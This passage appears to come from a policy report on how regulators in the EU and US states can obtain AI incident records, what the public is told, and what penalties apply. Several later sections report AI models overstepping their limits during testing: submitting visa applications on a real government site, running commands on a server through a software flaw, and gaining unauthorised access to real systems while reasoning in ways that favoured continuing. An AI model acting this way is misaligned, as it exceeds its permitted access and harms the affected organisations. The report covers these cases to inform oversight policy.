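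| State attorney general | Frontier developer | Suspected breach of the law | Documents and testimony |

### National authorities and high-risk systems

After an injury involving the triage system, Article 21 of the AI Act would probably give the authority its most useful power. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*, a provider that receives a reasoned request must supply the documents that demonstrate conformity and give access to the automatic logs under its control. The authority must explain its request, but it need not wait for an incident report or prove a breach first.

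Article 21 binds only providers. If the log is on the hospital's computers, the authority can instead use the EU's general regulation on product surveillance, which lets it demand documents and data and inspect premises. The European Commission's *Article 74* extends that regulation to everyone the AI Act covers, including deployers.

Article 74 also entitles the authority to full access to the provider's documentation and the data used to train, validate and test the system, as far as its tasks require. The authority can obtain source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements. It must also have exhausted the tests and checks possible with the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

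In the triage case, the provider could argue that the code was unnecessary because the 500 paired tests had already revealed the effect of a blank field. The authority would have a stronger case if the tests contradicted the provider's documents. This order of steps is reasonable for routine supervision, but it causes delays after an injury. Access is also tied to assessing whether the system meets legal requirements, while an investigator is looking for a cause. The authority therefore has to connect its question to a legal requirement, such as accuracy, which should not be difficult when a system has hurt someone.

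Article 74 does not mention model weights. The general regulation gives authorities access to embedded software where they need it to assess compliance. An authority could argue that this includes weights, though a provider might well dispute that.

If the triage software runs on another company's model, the national authority may need help from the AI Office. Under Article 75(3), which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, an authority that has made every appropriate effort to get information about the model can send the AI Office a reasoned request. Within 30 days, the AI Office must supply whatever information it considers relevant. If the authority first spends three weeks on its own efforts, the answer may arrive 51 days after the authority began. By then, a model company that deletes usage logs after 30 days would have deleted the logs from the incident, unless someone had told it at the start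 to preserve them.

The AI Office investigates cases itself when the same company, or companies in the same group, made both the model and the system. Exceptions include AI in Annex I products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Digital Omnibus, lets the AI Office ask for information by simple request or by formal decision. A company may decline a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. It must answer a formal decision. During an inspection, officials can also seal premises and records so that no one can alter them.

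Where national law requires a judge to authorise an inspection, the judge checks that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may ask how serious the suspected breach is, but may not demand the AI Office's file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. A national authority that suspects one of these companies can refer the matter to the AI Office, which has up to four months to say whether it will act. In a case about a hiring system, that wait could take up most of the six-month minimum for keeping logs, so the national authority should include a request to preserve the logs in its referral.

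### Equality bodies and other rights authorities

As first adopted, Article 77 of the AI Act would have let an equality body that suspected that a hiring system marked down women request the documentation directly and only inform the market surveillance authority. The Digital Omnibus changed this in July 2026, days before the article was due to apply. The body must now ask the market surveillance authority, which must provide access and, where necessary, obtain the material from the provider or deployer without undue delay. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* shows the old and new wording together.

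The new route adds a step, and a busy authority could delay access. But the amended article covers "any information or documentation", not just documentation as before, which makes it easier to argue that logs are included. It also removes the old limit to high-risk uses listed in Annex III. An equality body with few technical staff may also benefit, because a specialist authority now has to collect the records for it.

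If the documents are not enough to establish whether an infringement occurred, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing of a high-risk system. The authority must do so within a reasonable time and involve the equality body closely. For the hiring system, the testers could submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in a career break, to check whether the current version penalises it. They would still need the old logs to find the women whom an earlier version rejected.

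### The Commission and general-purpose models

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models do not depend on the postponed rules, and it has been able to use them since August 2026. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can request the documentation that the Act requires providers to draw up, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Providers of models with systemic risk must document serious incidents, so the Commission can request those records. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to make a request, but the panel must give good reasons.

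Documents may not be enough, because the provider wrote them. The European Commission's *Article 92* therefore allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, after consulting the board of member states' representatives. It can do this to assess compliance when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes access to the model, including its source code, as the most significant part of this power.

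The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission may also ask to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running, and for every level of access that the provider's employees have. The provider must remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. This white-box access goes well beyond what Article 74 expressly gives a national authority.

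An evaluation shows what a model can do under test. To explain an incident, the Commission would also need the version of the model involved and the records from that day. It can request the records under Article 91, but if the provider has overwritten that version, even employee-level access would give the Commission only the version that replaced it. The Commission's power is also less certain when a model escapes from a test before release.

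### What US state authorities can obtain

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives incident reports from developers and summaries of their assessments of risk from using their own models internally. SB 53 gives the office no power to demand logs, question engineers or test a model. If a developer writes that it regained control of a model within an hour, officials cannot require evidence for the claim. They have less than black-box access, because they may be unable to run a model that the developer has not released.

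The office can pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Counsel Stack's text of the statute requires officials to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cyber security and national security when they do so. Receiving the report does not give any of these bodies a right to the records behind it.

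California's attorney general has a general power to issue subpoenas in an investigation, and New York's can issue them when investigating repeated illegality in business. In any of the three states with frontier-AI laws, an attorney general who sues a developer can also demand documents during the lawsuit.

These powers usually depend on a suspected breach of the law. A developer that lost control of a model would not have breached SB 53 if it had reported the incident on time and followed its published safety framework throughout. The attorney general might then have no grounds to demand the logs, even though other developers could learn a lot from them. If the developer had departed from its framework, the attorney general could investigate, but a short incident report is unlikely to reveal the departure.

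ARI, an advocacy group, made a similar criticism in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), before SB 53 took effect. It found no systematic way to verify compliance and expected enforcement to depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI was arguing against making the law a national standard, but the text of SB 53 supports its criticism.

New York and Illinois do little better, since their reports can be even shorter. New York developers will send theirs to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Arnold and Llerena recommend that legislators add powers to investigate, because officials often cannot know which details they need until after a serious incident. Officials would want to know, for example, how secure the test environment was, what instructions the model had and how long the developer took to notice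 the problem. The answer to one question often determines the next, so a longer reporting form would be a poor substitute for an investigator.

### Independent auditors

Auditors could give the states some of the access they lack. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors. But scheduled audits are designed to check whether a company follows its rules, and an incident in the month after an audit may go unexamined until the next audit. The auditor may also have no right to see the incident logs unless the law or the contract grants that right.

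California has started by addressing who may check AI systems. In September 2026 the governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) says the laws create a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI systems and models, and a state registry of AI auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the governor's office calls them the country's first standards for independent AI audits. A registry helps the state find a qualified auditor, but registration alone does not give an auditor access to a developer's records.

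A week later, the governor ordered officials to speed up independent oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026). The state's November recommendations for independent testing at every stage would go further if the legislature adopted them.

At the federal level, the requirement for outside auditors is voluntary and comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. A voluntary commitment can put an auditor in place quickly, but it does not give a regulator the legal right to see the auditor's findings.

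The usual objection to auditors is that the company pays them and can choose a more lenient firm next time. Registration and rules on independence reduce this problem without removing it. An incident creates a further conflict, because an auditor that approved a developer's monitoring in March would be judging its own work if it investigated a failure of that monitoring in April.

Auditors have a large advantage because they already know the company's systems. An auditor could copy the relevant records within hours, before a state agency had found someone to send. Arnold and Llerena consider third-party auditors well placed to gather facts after an incident. It would be sensible for the existing auditor to secure the evidence at once and for a different investigator to analyse it.

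### How aviation separates investigation from enforcement

Aviation law already separates accident investigation from enforcement. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international civil aviation, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft and enforces the rules. The NTSB can therefore criticise the FAA's decisions. The separation is incomplete, because the FAA takes part in the NTSB's investigations.

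Air accident investigators take control of the evidence early. A US airline must preserve the wreckage, the recorders and the related records until the NTSB takes custody or releases them. EU law gives investigators immediate access to the flight recorders and control over them.

The NTSB also depends on the companies' knowledge. It can admit the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union as parties to an investigation, and their specialists help examine the evidence under an NTSB investigator. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers to represent them. The parties can propose findings, but the NTSB analyses the evidence and decides the probable cause without them.

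US law restricts the release and use of accident investigation material. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) may not release cockpit voice recordings, although it publishes the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant. A court can allow limited use of a recording if the parties cannot get a fair trial without it. Litigants may not use the NTSB's report on an accident's cause as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but they may use its investigators' factual reports. The restrictions encourage crews to speak freely in the cockpit and companies to cooperate, while leaving the basic facts available to injured people.

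An accident in January 2024 shows the strength of this model and its dependence on earlier records. A panel called a door plug blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off before the recording was overwritten. The NTSB found that four bolts had been missing since workers at Boeing's factory removed the plug and put it back. Boeing had no record of the removal and no longer had security video from that period, because it kept video for only 30 days. The NTSB explained the accident and criticised Boeing's training and oversight, but it never identified who had opened the plug.

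During the same investigation, Boeing gave journalists information that the NTSB had not released. The NTSB cut off the company's access to investigative information but let it remain a party. Company experts are useful, but investigators need the power to remove them. Without that power, the company would get early notice of the evidence and a chance to shape the public account.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that AI investigators also learn from how aviation classifies causes. One aviation system has four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions around it, supervision, and the organisation's influence. In the triage case, an investigator using this system would look beyond the nurse's blank field to the supplier's testing and the hospital's reasons for relying on the ranking.

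### Where the comparison with aviation fails

A plane crash is obvious, but a biased hiring system can run for months before anyone suspects it. An investigation body for AI would therefore need a way to find cases, and to choose among them, because it could not examine every harmful output. Flight recorders also store known measurements in known formats, while two AI developers may log quite different things, so the body would depend on a recording standard that is not yet final.

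Custody also works differently for AI systems than for aircraft. When the NTSB holds an aircraft's wreckage, nobody else can use it. Someone investigating an AI incident would normally take a copy of the system, and the original might go on ranking patients in other hospitals. If it does, warning the public is more urgent than it usually is after a crash. Unlike wreckage, the copy is also a security risk, because a thief could run the stolen weights.

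The parties to an aviation accident investigation often have opposing interests. An airline has reason to challenge the manufacturer's account, and the pilots' union has reason to challenge both. But when a frontier model misbehaves inside the company that developed it, that company may be the only party with any technical knowledge of the incident. An investigator could bring in outside experts or a customer who uses the model, but neither would know the system as well.

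Many AI incidents involve attackers. In US aviation, the FBI can take over as lead investigator when an accident appears to result from a crime. If hidden instructions in an email caused an AI agent to leak data, investigators might not know for weeks whether they were dealing with a fault, a crime or both. Laws on AI incidents would therefore need to state in advance who keeps the evidence and who may use it.

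Of the aviation rules, the secrecy of cockpit recordings is the least suited to AI incidents. It keeps pilots' last words from being broadcast and encourages pilots to talk normally at work, a concern that doesn't apply to an AI system's log. A blanket ban on using AI logs in court would mostly protect the company. Users' conversations in the log still deserve protection for privacy reasons, and interviews with engineers deserve protection similar to the aviation rule so that engineers answer frankly.

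These differences weaken the case for copying the whole model, but the case for a separate investigator remains strong. Under the AI Act, the authority that asks a provider to explain its mistake can also start proceedings against it, so the company's lawyers will check every answer. A separate body might learn more, as long as the enforcer could still use its own powers to obtain the original logs. The US investigation agency that CSET proposed would be such a body, but Congress has not created one.

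### Trade secrets, security and expertise

Developers object that wide access would expose trade secrets. The concern is legitimate, since a copied training method may be worth a great deal to a competitor. Article 78 of the AI Act imposes confidentiality duties and requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data and to delete them when they are no longer needed. When a company under investigation asks to see the Commission's file, the implementing regulation allows only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts to read other companies' confidential documents, and they may not pass the contents to their client.

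These rules do not justify refusing access altogether. An investigator can often examine code on the developer's premises without taking a copy, and the grey-box records that explain most of an incident are usually less valuable to a competitor than the model's weights. The developer also has a reason to exaggerate how much must stay secret, because the same documents may reveal both a trade secret and a mistake. A judge or an independent expert, for example, should therefore decide disputed claims.

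Security is a stronger objection. An agency that stored the weights of several frontier models would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services, and incident logs may contain attack methods that work. Regulators can avoid making new copies by using remote access or inspecting at the developer's site. Before appointing outside experts, the Commission must also check their security arrangements.

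The Commission can require a provider to switch off logging of evaluators' activity, to the extent necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This stops the provider from learning which tests to prepare for, but it also weakens security by removing a record that could expose a dishonest expert or an intruder using an expert's account. The Commission could solve this problem by keeping its own log, which the provider cannot access, for as long as anyone might dispute the evaluation.

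Confidential information can also be useful abroad. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) allows the Commission and EU countries to share it with other countries under confidentiality agreements. If the AI Office learned of a flaw in a US company's model, such an agreement would let it warn US officials. Arnold and Llerena also criticise some US state laws, such as Illinois's, for restricting what agencies may share about developers' internal use of models. Such restrictions protect developers' secrets but may prevent a warning from reaching the federal agencies best able to assess it.

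Access has little value if the regulator cannot interpret what it receives. A small authority could obtain a model's weights but have nobody able to examine them. The AI Office can appoint outside experts and auditors and, if national authorities agree, borrow their investigators. It can also recover its costs from companies that do not comply. National authorities can propose joint investigations with one another or with the Commission.

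Independent experts are scarce, and many have worked for the companies they would examine. Ziosi and her co-authors call for California to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. Even in their own group, one contributor has moved to Anthropic since working on the report, an adviser has moved to OpenAI, and another contributor now works at California's Office of Emergency Services. When the Commission chooses an expert, it must consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, but these do not automatically disqualify the expert. Disqualifying them automatically would exclude some of the people who understand the models best. Publishing experts' past employers and appointing two experts with different backgrounds would be a better safeguard, though it would make each investigation more expensive.

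## What the public is told

Reporting laws mainly require disclosure to the authority, and some keep its files closed to the public. Many countries have no settled reporting system. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

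### California's closed files and annual totals

SB 53 exempts critical safety incident reports from the California Public Records Act, the law that normally lets anyone request documents held by the state. The exemption covers the whole report, so officials do not have to consider releasing a redacted version. It also covers whistleblowers' reports and developers' summaries of the risks of using their models internally. Developers can still publish their own reports.

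From 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cyber security, public safety or national security. SB 53 does not expressly require the office to publish the report, although reports to the legislature are normally public.

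Anonymous totals work well when there are thousands of similar events, but there are only a few frontier developers, and hardly any incidents have met California's definition. If the first summary covers a single incident, readers may be able to guess the company from the news, which gives the office a reason to write very little about it. A total of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing serious happened, that developers had missed incidents, or that they had decided the incidents did not qualify.

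The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that amendments removed assessments of internal-use risk from the bill's public disclosure requirements and replaced them with the confidential summaries. Developers must still publish some documents, such as a large developer's safety framework and a transparency report for each new model, but these mostly describe plans and tests. A developer that redacts one of these documents must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can. This tells readers that something is missing, but they may never learn that an incident report exists.

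The New York office that will receive incident reports is due to publish annual reports. The general public-records laws in New York and Illinois protect trade secrets, so anyone who requested an individual incident report would probably get a heavily redacted copy at best.

### What EU authorities can publish

Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a market surveillance authority that receives a serious incident report must notify the European Commission. Article 73 does not require either body to publish the report. However, the EU's general regulation on product surveillance requires authorities to publish any information they consider relevant to protecting users. Authorities can also order a company to recall a product and alert the public to the danger.

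An authority could warn every hospital that used the faulty triage software, without waiting for the full investigation. Whether it does depends on its own judgement of what users need to know, and the confidentiality duties in Article 78 give it a reason to be cautious. If it stayed silent, a patient who wanted to know why might have no report to cite.

The Act also provides for a public database of high-risk systems in most Annex III areas. Each entry must show whether the system is still on the market or the provider has recalled it, but need not give the reason for a recall. Entries for police and migration systems go into a section that the public cannot see.

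Anyone can ask the Commission for its documents under the EU's general law on public access. The Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. This is better for the public than California's blanket exemption, because officials have to give reasons for a refusal and the applicant can challenge it in court. But the process is slow, and an open investigation will usually give the Commission grounds to refuse.

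### Crash reports that anyone can download

US vehicle regulation shows that an authority can routinely publish individual incident reports. Since 2021, the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order. The order covers automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. A crash can qualify if the system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, whether or not the system was at fault.

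As amended in June 2025, the order gives companies five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involve a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving systems, companies must also report each month any lesser crashes that cause more than $1,000 of property damage. These thresholds are far lower than those in the state frontier-AI laws, and companies do not have to determine the cause before reporting.

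NHTSA publishes the reports as tables that anyone can download. Researchers can use them to compare where crashes happen, what the vehicle hit, how fast it was travelling and how badly people were hurt. They have to remove duplicates first, because several companies may report the same crash.

The tables do not show how far each company's vehicles drove. Suppose a robotaxi company has 20 crashes in its first year and 30 in its second, while its mileage rises from one million to three million. The number of crashes has gone up by half, but the rate has fallen from 20 to 10 per million miles.

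California's motor vehicle department collects collision reports and mileage from companies testing automated vehicles. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these records with a public incident database that relies mainly on news reports. The database contained 75 incidents involving automated vehicles over almost 11 years, and incidents took an average of 170 days to be reported. News coverage also favours dramatic cases over minor ones. Abraham and colleagues corrected for delay, media attention and growth in use, but still found statistical models alone inadequate for judging the risk. They recommended that experts interpret the results.

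The same problem would arise with medical software. If an authority announced that a triage system had produced 12 dangerous rankings, nobody could judge the risk without knowing whether the system had ranked 2,000 patients or two million. A public register of AI incidents should therefore include how much each system was used, at least as a range if the exact figure is commercially sensitive.

NHTSA withholds personal details, such as the exact location of a crash. Companies can also ask it to withhold the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the system was operating in the conditions it was designed for. Tesla withheld its written accounts for years. Without the software version, researchers cannot tell whether crashes became more common after an update. It may also be hard to tell from a report with no written account whether a robotaxi drove into a stationary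 car or another driver hit the robotaxi while it was waiting at a light.

The published fields can still reveal patterns that deserve an inquiry. AI regulators could copy the arrangement for common harms, but they would first need standard fields. "Speed before impact" means much the same for every car, but a hiring system and a coding agent share few measurements.

### Twenty visa applications

Without a duty to publish, the public depends on what companies and officials choose to reveal. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic told the US State Department about the 20 visa applications its model had submitted during testing. According to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), a department official said the model had submitted one in May and 19 in August and had not compromised the department's systems.

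The next day, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which listed submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four types of unintended behaviour. It did not name the organisations involved and limited the detail about each case, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and notified each government agency concerned.

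The public therefore learned about the case from two accounts, neither of which would have been enough alone. Anthropic's report placed it in a wider pattern, alongside other cases in which a model had got round access restrictions. A government official said that it involved 20 visa applications, and gave figures showing that the model had done the same thing in two different months.

The security argument for leaving out names is weak in the visa case, because the form was already public and knowing that a model had filled it in would have given an attacker little help. The argument is much stronger for another type of behaviour in the report, in which Claude, Anthropic's model, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Naming an organisation that had not yet fixed such a flaw would invite others to exploit it.

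The White House's Super Intelligence Force told Anthropic that it expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public". Curi and colleagues pointed out that the task force did not make clear how it would enforce its demands on AI companies. It also did not explain what a company should do when an affected organisation asks for anonymity. Some of the organisations in Anthropic's report were government agencies, so officials may have been asking for both disclosure and anonymity.

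### What outside reviewers could not show

A company can let independent experts read evidence it does not want to publish. Anthropic did this with its August 2026 risk report, which the evaluation group METR reviewed in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. But examples Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

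Someone who read only the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. The review corrected that impression without revealing the examples, which is a useful result for a short exercise. But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal report and could not check the underlying records. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions, but readers should not have to rely on a company choosing not to use those rights.

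In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk.

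METR's agreement also allowed it to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table is much better than an unexplained gap, but it cannot replace the evidence. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to trust METR's judgement on the points where experts were most likely to disagree.

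### How much secrecy is justified

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists should be able to examine the evidence and reach their own conclusions, because their incentives differ from those of AI companies' employees, who may gain more from faster development. Publication also helps companies learn from each other, since legal and social barriers make it hard for competitors to share detailed information privately. A developer that reads exactly how another company's test environment failed can check its own right away.

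Cotra also argues that publication lets people judge the evaluators. If an auditor announces only that a company's safeguards are adequate, outsiders cannot tell a careful investigation from a friendly one. The argument applies equally to regulators. A state office could take no action on a serious report for a year, and an anonymous annual total would not reveal this.

Privacy is a good reason to withhold some of the evidence. An account of a man who suffered heart damage after a four-hour wait at a named hospital could identify him to his neighbours, even if it doesn't name him. An authority can publish the software version and the type of fault while leaving out the hospital and the date. It should then make sure the hospital tells the affected patients directly, since they would not recognise their case in the public account.

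Security usually justifies delaying disclosure rather than keeping information secret permanently. Publishing the details of a software flaw is dangerous until the people who run the software have repaired it, but afterwards it mostly helps others avoid the same mistake. Methods for making a biological weapon are an exception because no update can make them harmless.

Trade secrets can remain valuable for longer. Anthropic explained its November redactions partly on safety grounds, arguing that publishing a faster way to develop AI could help less careful companies. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and the public cannot tell which purpose a particular redaction serves.

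The effect on candour is harder to resolve. Hoefer notes that a frank report may reveal what engineers knew and when, which could help a plaintiff or prosecutor. If a company expects the public to read its first account, its lawyers may replace "the monitor had been off since June" with "monitoring was limited". An authority could reduce this risk by keeping the company's account confidential at first and writing the public version itself. This would take little staff time while there are so few reportable incidents.

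### Notice first, findings later

These considerations favour publishing in stages. The company or authority would quickly issue a short notice, then publish detailed findings when the investigation was further along. Vetted readers would have access to the raw records, such as prompts and complete logs.

Anthropic's disclosures about its cyber security tests show both the value and the risk of a quick notice. On 30 July 2026 the company described three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the step-by-step records of test runs. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress from Texas, wrote to ask the company which models and dates the search covered and whether these were the only such incidents.

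In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which dated from January. Its first search had missed the transcripts containing the incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. The scale of the search matters because readers can't judge a finding of "no further incidents" without knowing where the company looked.

The later report also changed the explanation. In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that the internet they had reached was a simulation. In further tests, one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, behaved much the same when given clearer signs that the network was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had acted recklessly,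 and it regretted making such strong claims about what they believed.

The July notice was still worth publishing, since waiting for a complete analysis would have kept the three incidents from the public for another six weeks. But it gave a cause too soon. A first notice should give the known facts, including the system involved, the harm, whether the danger continues and what users should do. It should label any cause as provisional, and the company should have a duty to correct it if it proves wrong.

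A public body can also issue the first notice. On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a report on a separate incident involving Mythos 5. In nine of 43 test runs, the model had taken unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October, the same day as an independent report. The public therefore had the basic facts from the institute 80 days before the company's fuller analysis, and the company was not the only source of the later findings.

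Restricting every raw record to vetted readers would be too cautious. In September, Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident from its own tests, so anyone can compare the model's actions with the company's interpretation. A test transcript may contain little personal data, and an investigator can remove passwords and victims' names, but a hospital log contains much more that needs protection. The default should depend on what a record contains, and a company that wants to restrict a record should have to give a reason.

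Who reads the restricted records matters as much as how many people read them. If the company selects the readers and can veto what they write, the arrangement may fail when the findings are most damaging. A regulator could instead appoint the readers, settle disputes over redactions and set a date for reviewing each redaction, since one that protects an unrepaired server might not be justified after the repair.

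## Penalties, protection for those who report, and the incentive to record less

A company that breaks its recording or reporting duties may be fined, and the maximum fine depends on which duty it broke and who supervises it. Some failures carry no separate penalty, which can make it cheaper for a company to keep fewer records.

### Fines under the EU AI Act

Article 99 of the AI Act, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* gives in its amended form, sets the maximum fines for AI systems. Providers that breach their obligations in Article 16, and deployers that breach theirs in Article 26, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Those obligations include keeping logs, so this maximum would apply to a triage supplier that kept none and to a hospital that deleted its logs after two months. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is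 the lower of the two figures, so a supplier with a turnover of €20 million would pay at most €600,000.

Article 73, which requires providers to report serious incidents, is not on the list. Member states must still set penalties for breaking it, but they choose the amount, so the same failure to report may cost a company more in one country than in another. The €15 million limit does apply to a hospital that fails to tell the provider and the authority about a serious incident, because that duty is in Article 26. The Act thus sets a maximum fine for the hospital but none for the provider, which knows more about the software. However, a public hospital might pay nothing, because each country decides to what extent it fines public bodies.

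There is no such gap for systems the AI Office supervises, such as a hiring system that a company built on its own general-purpose model. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, the AI Office can fine such a company up to the same €15 million or 3% for any infringement, including those that Article 99 does not list.

A company can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but only if it gave the information in reply to a request. Companies file a first incident report without such a request, so a misleading one appears to fall outside this rule. The authority would have to rely on national penalties, or request information and fine the company if the reply was also misleading. The limit is also much lower than the one for missing logs. A company with a turnover of €2 billion risks up to €60 million for failing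 to keep a log and up to €20 million for a misleading answer about it.

When authorities set a fine, they consider whether the company acted intentionally, whether it cooperated and whether it reported the infringement to them. This gives companies some reason to report, but they cannot know in advance how much reporting will reduce the fine.

For general-purpose models, the Commission can fine a provider under Article 101 up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The same limit applies to failing to document or report a serious incident, giving misleading answers and refusing access to the model.

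Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, a provider has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, which could cost the provider far more than the fine.

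### Penalties in California, New York and Illinois

In all three states, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under the frontier-AI law. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law) sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or does not follow its own safety framework. New York's *Section 1427* (New York State Senate, 2026) covers the same failures, with a limit of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois uses New York's amounts and, as Clark Hill explains, also penalises developers that fail to obtain the required audits.

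| Regime | Who brings the case | Failing to keep records | Failing to report | False or misleading information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most high-risk systems | National authority or court | €15 million or 3% | Each country decides | €7.5 million or 1%, for replies to requests |
| AI Act, systems under the AI Office | AI Office | €15 million or 3% | €15 million or 3% | €7.5 million or 1%, for replies to requests |
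| AI Act, general-purpose models | Commission | €15 million or 3% | €15 million or 3% | €15 million or 3% |
| California | Attorney general | None listed | $1 million | $1 million |
| New York | Attorney general | None listed | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | Attorney general | None listed | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

California and New York require developers to keep unredacted versions of published documents for five years, but neither lists a penalty for discarding them. If a developer promises in its framework to keep usage logs, a state can penalise it for breaking that promise, so a cautious lawyer would advise leaving the promise out.

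The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers in California must also report critical safety incidents. A smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law, but the attorney general could not seek a civil penalty under this section.

Legislators first planned much higher maximum penalties. A California State Assembly analysis records that amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes a similar cut in New York, where the original limits were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so bad publicity is likely to worry it more than the penalty.

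### When keeping no records is cheaper

Honest records can prove that a company broke the law or caused an injury. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, warn that companies may deliberately document less if they fear that others will use the documents in a lawsuit. Wei and Heim cite Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, who studied cyberattacks and found that lawyers sometimes discourage investigators from putting their findings in writing.

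A simple model shows when this pays. Let *L* be the cost, in fines and damages, that a company expects if it keeps honest records. Let *q* be the probability that an authority discovers that records are missing, and *M* the penalty for not having them. A company that cares only about money will prefer to keep none if

*qM* < *L*.

The figures below are invented, apart from the €600,000 maximum for a triage supplier with a turnover of €20 million.

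| Situation | *L* | *q* | *M* | *qM* | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | €200,000 | 10% | €600,000 | €60,000 | Keep no records |
| More audits | €200,000 | 40% | €600,000 | €240,000 | Keep records |
| Higher penalty | €200,000 | 10% | €2,400,000 | €240,000 | Keep records |
| Safe harbour | €50,000 | 10% | €600,000 | €60,000 | Keep records |
| Some audits and a partial safe harbour | €100,000 | 20% | €600,000 | €120,000 | Keep records |
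| Certain discovery but no penalty | €200,000 | 100% | €0 | €0 | Keep no records |

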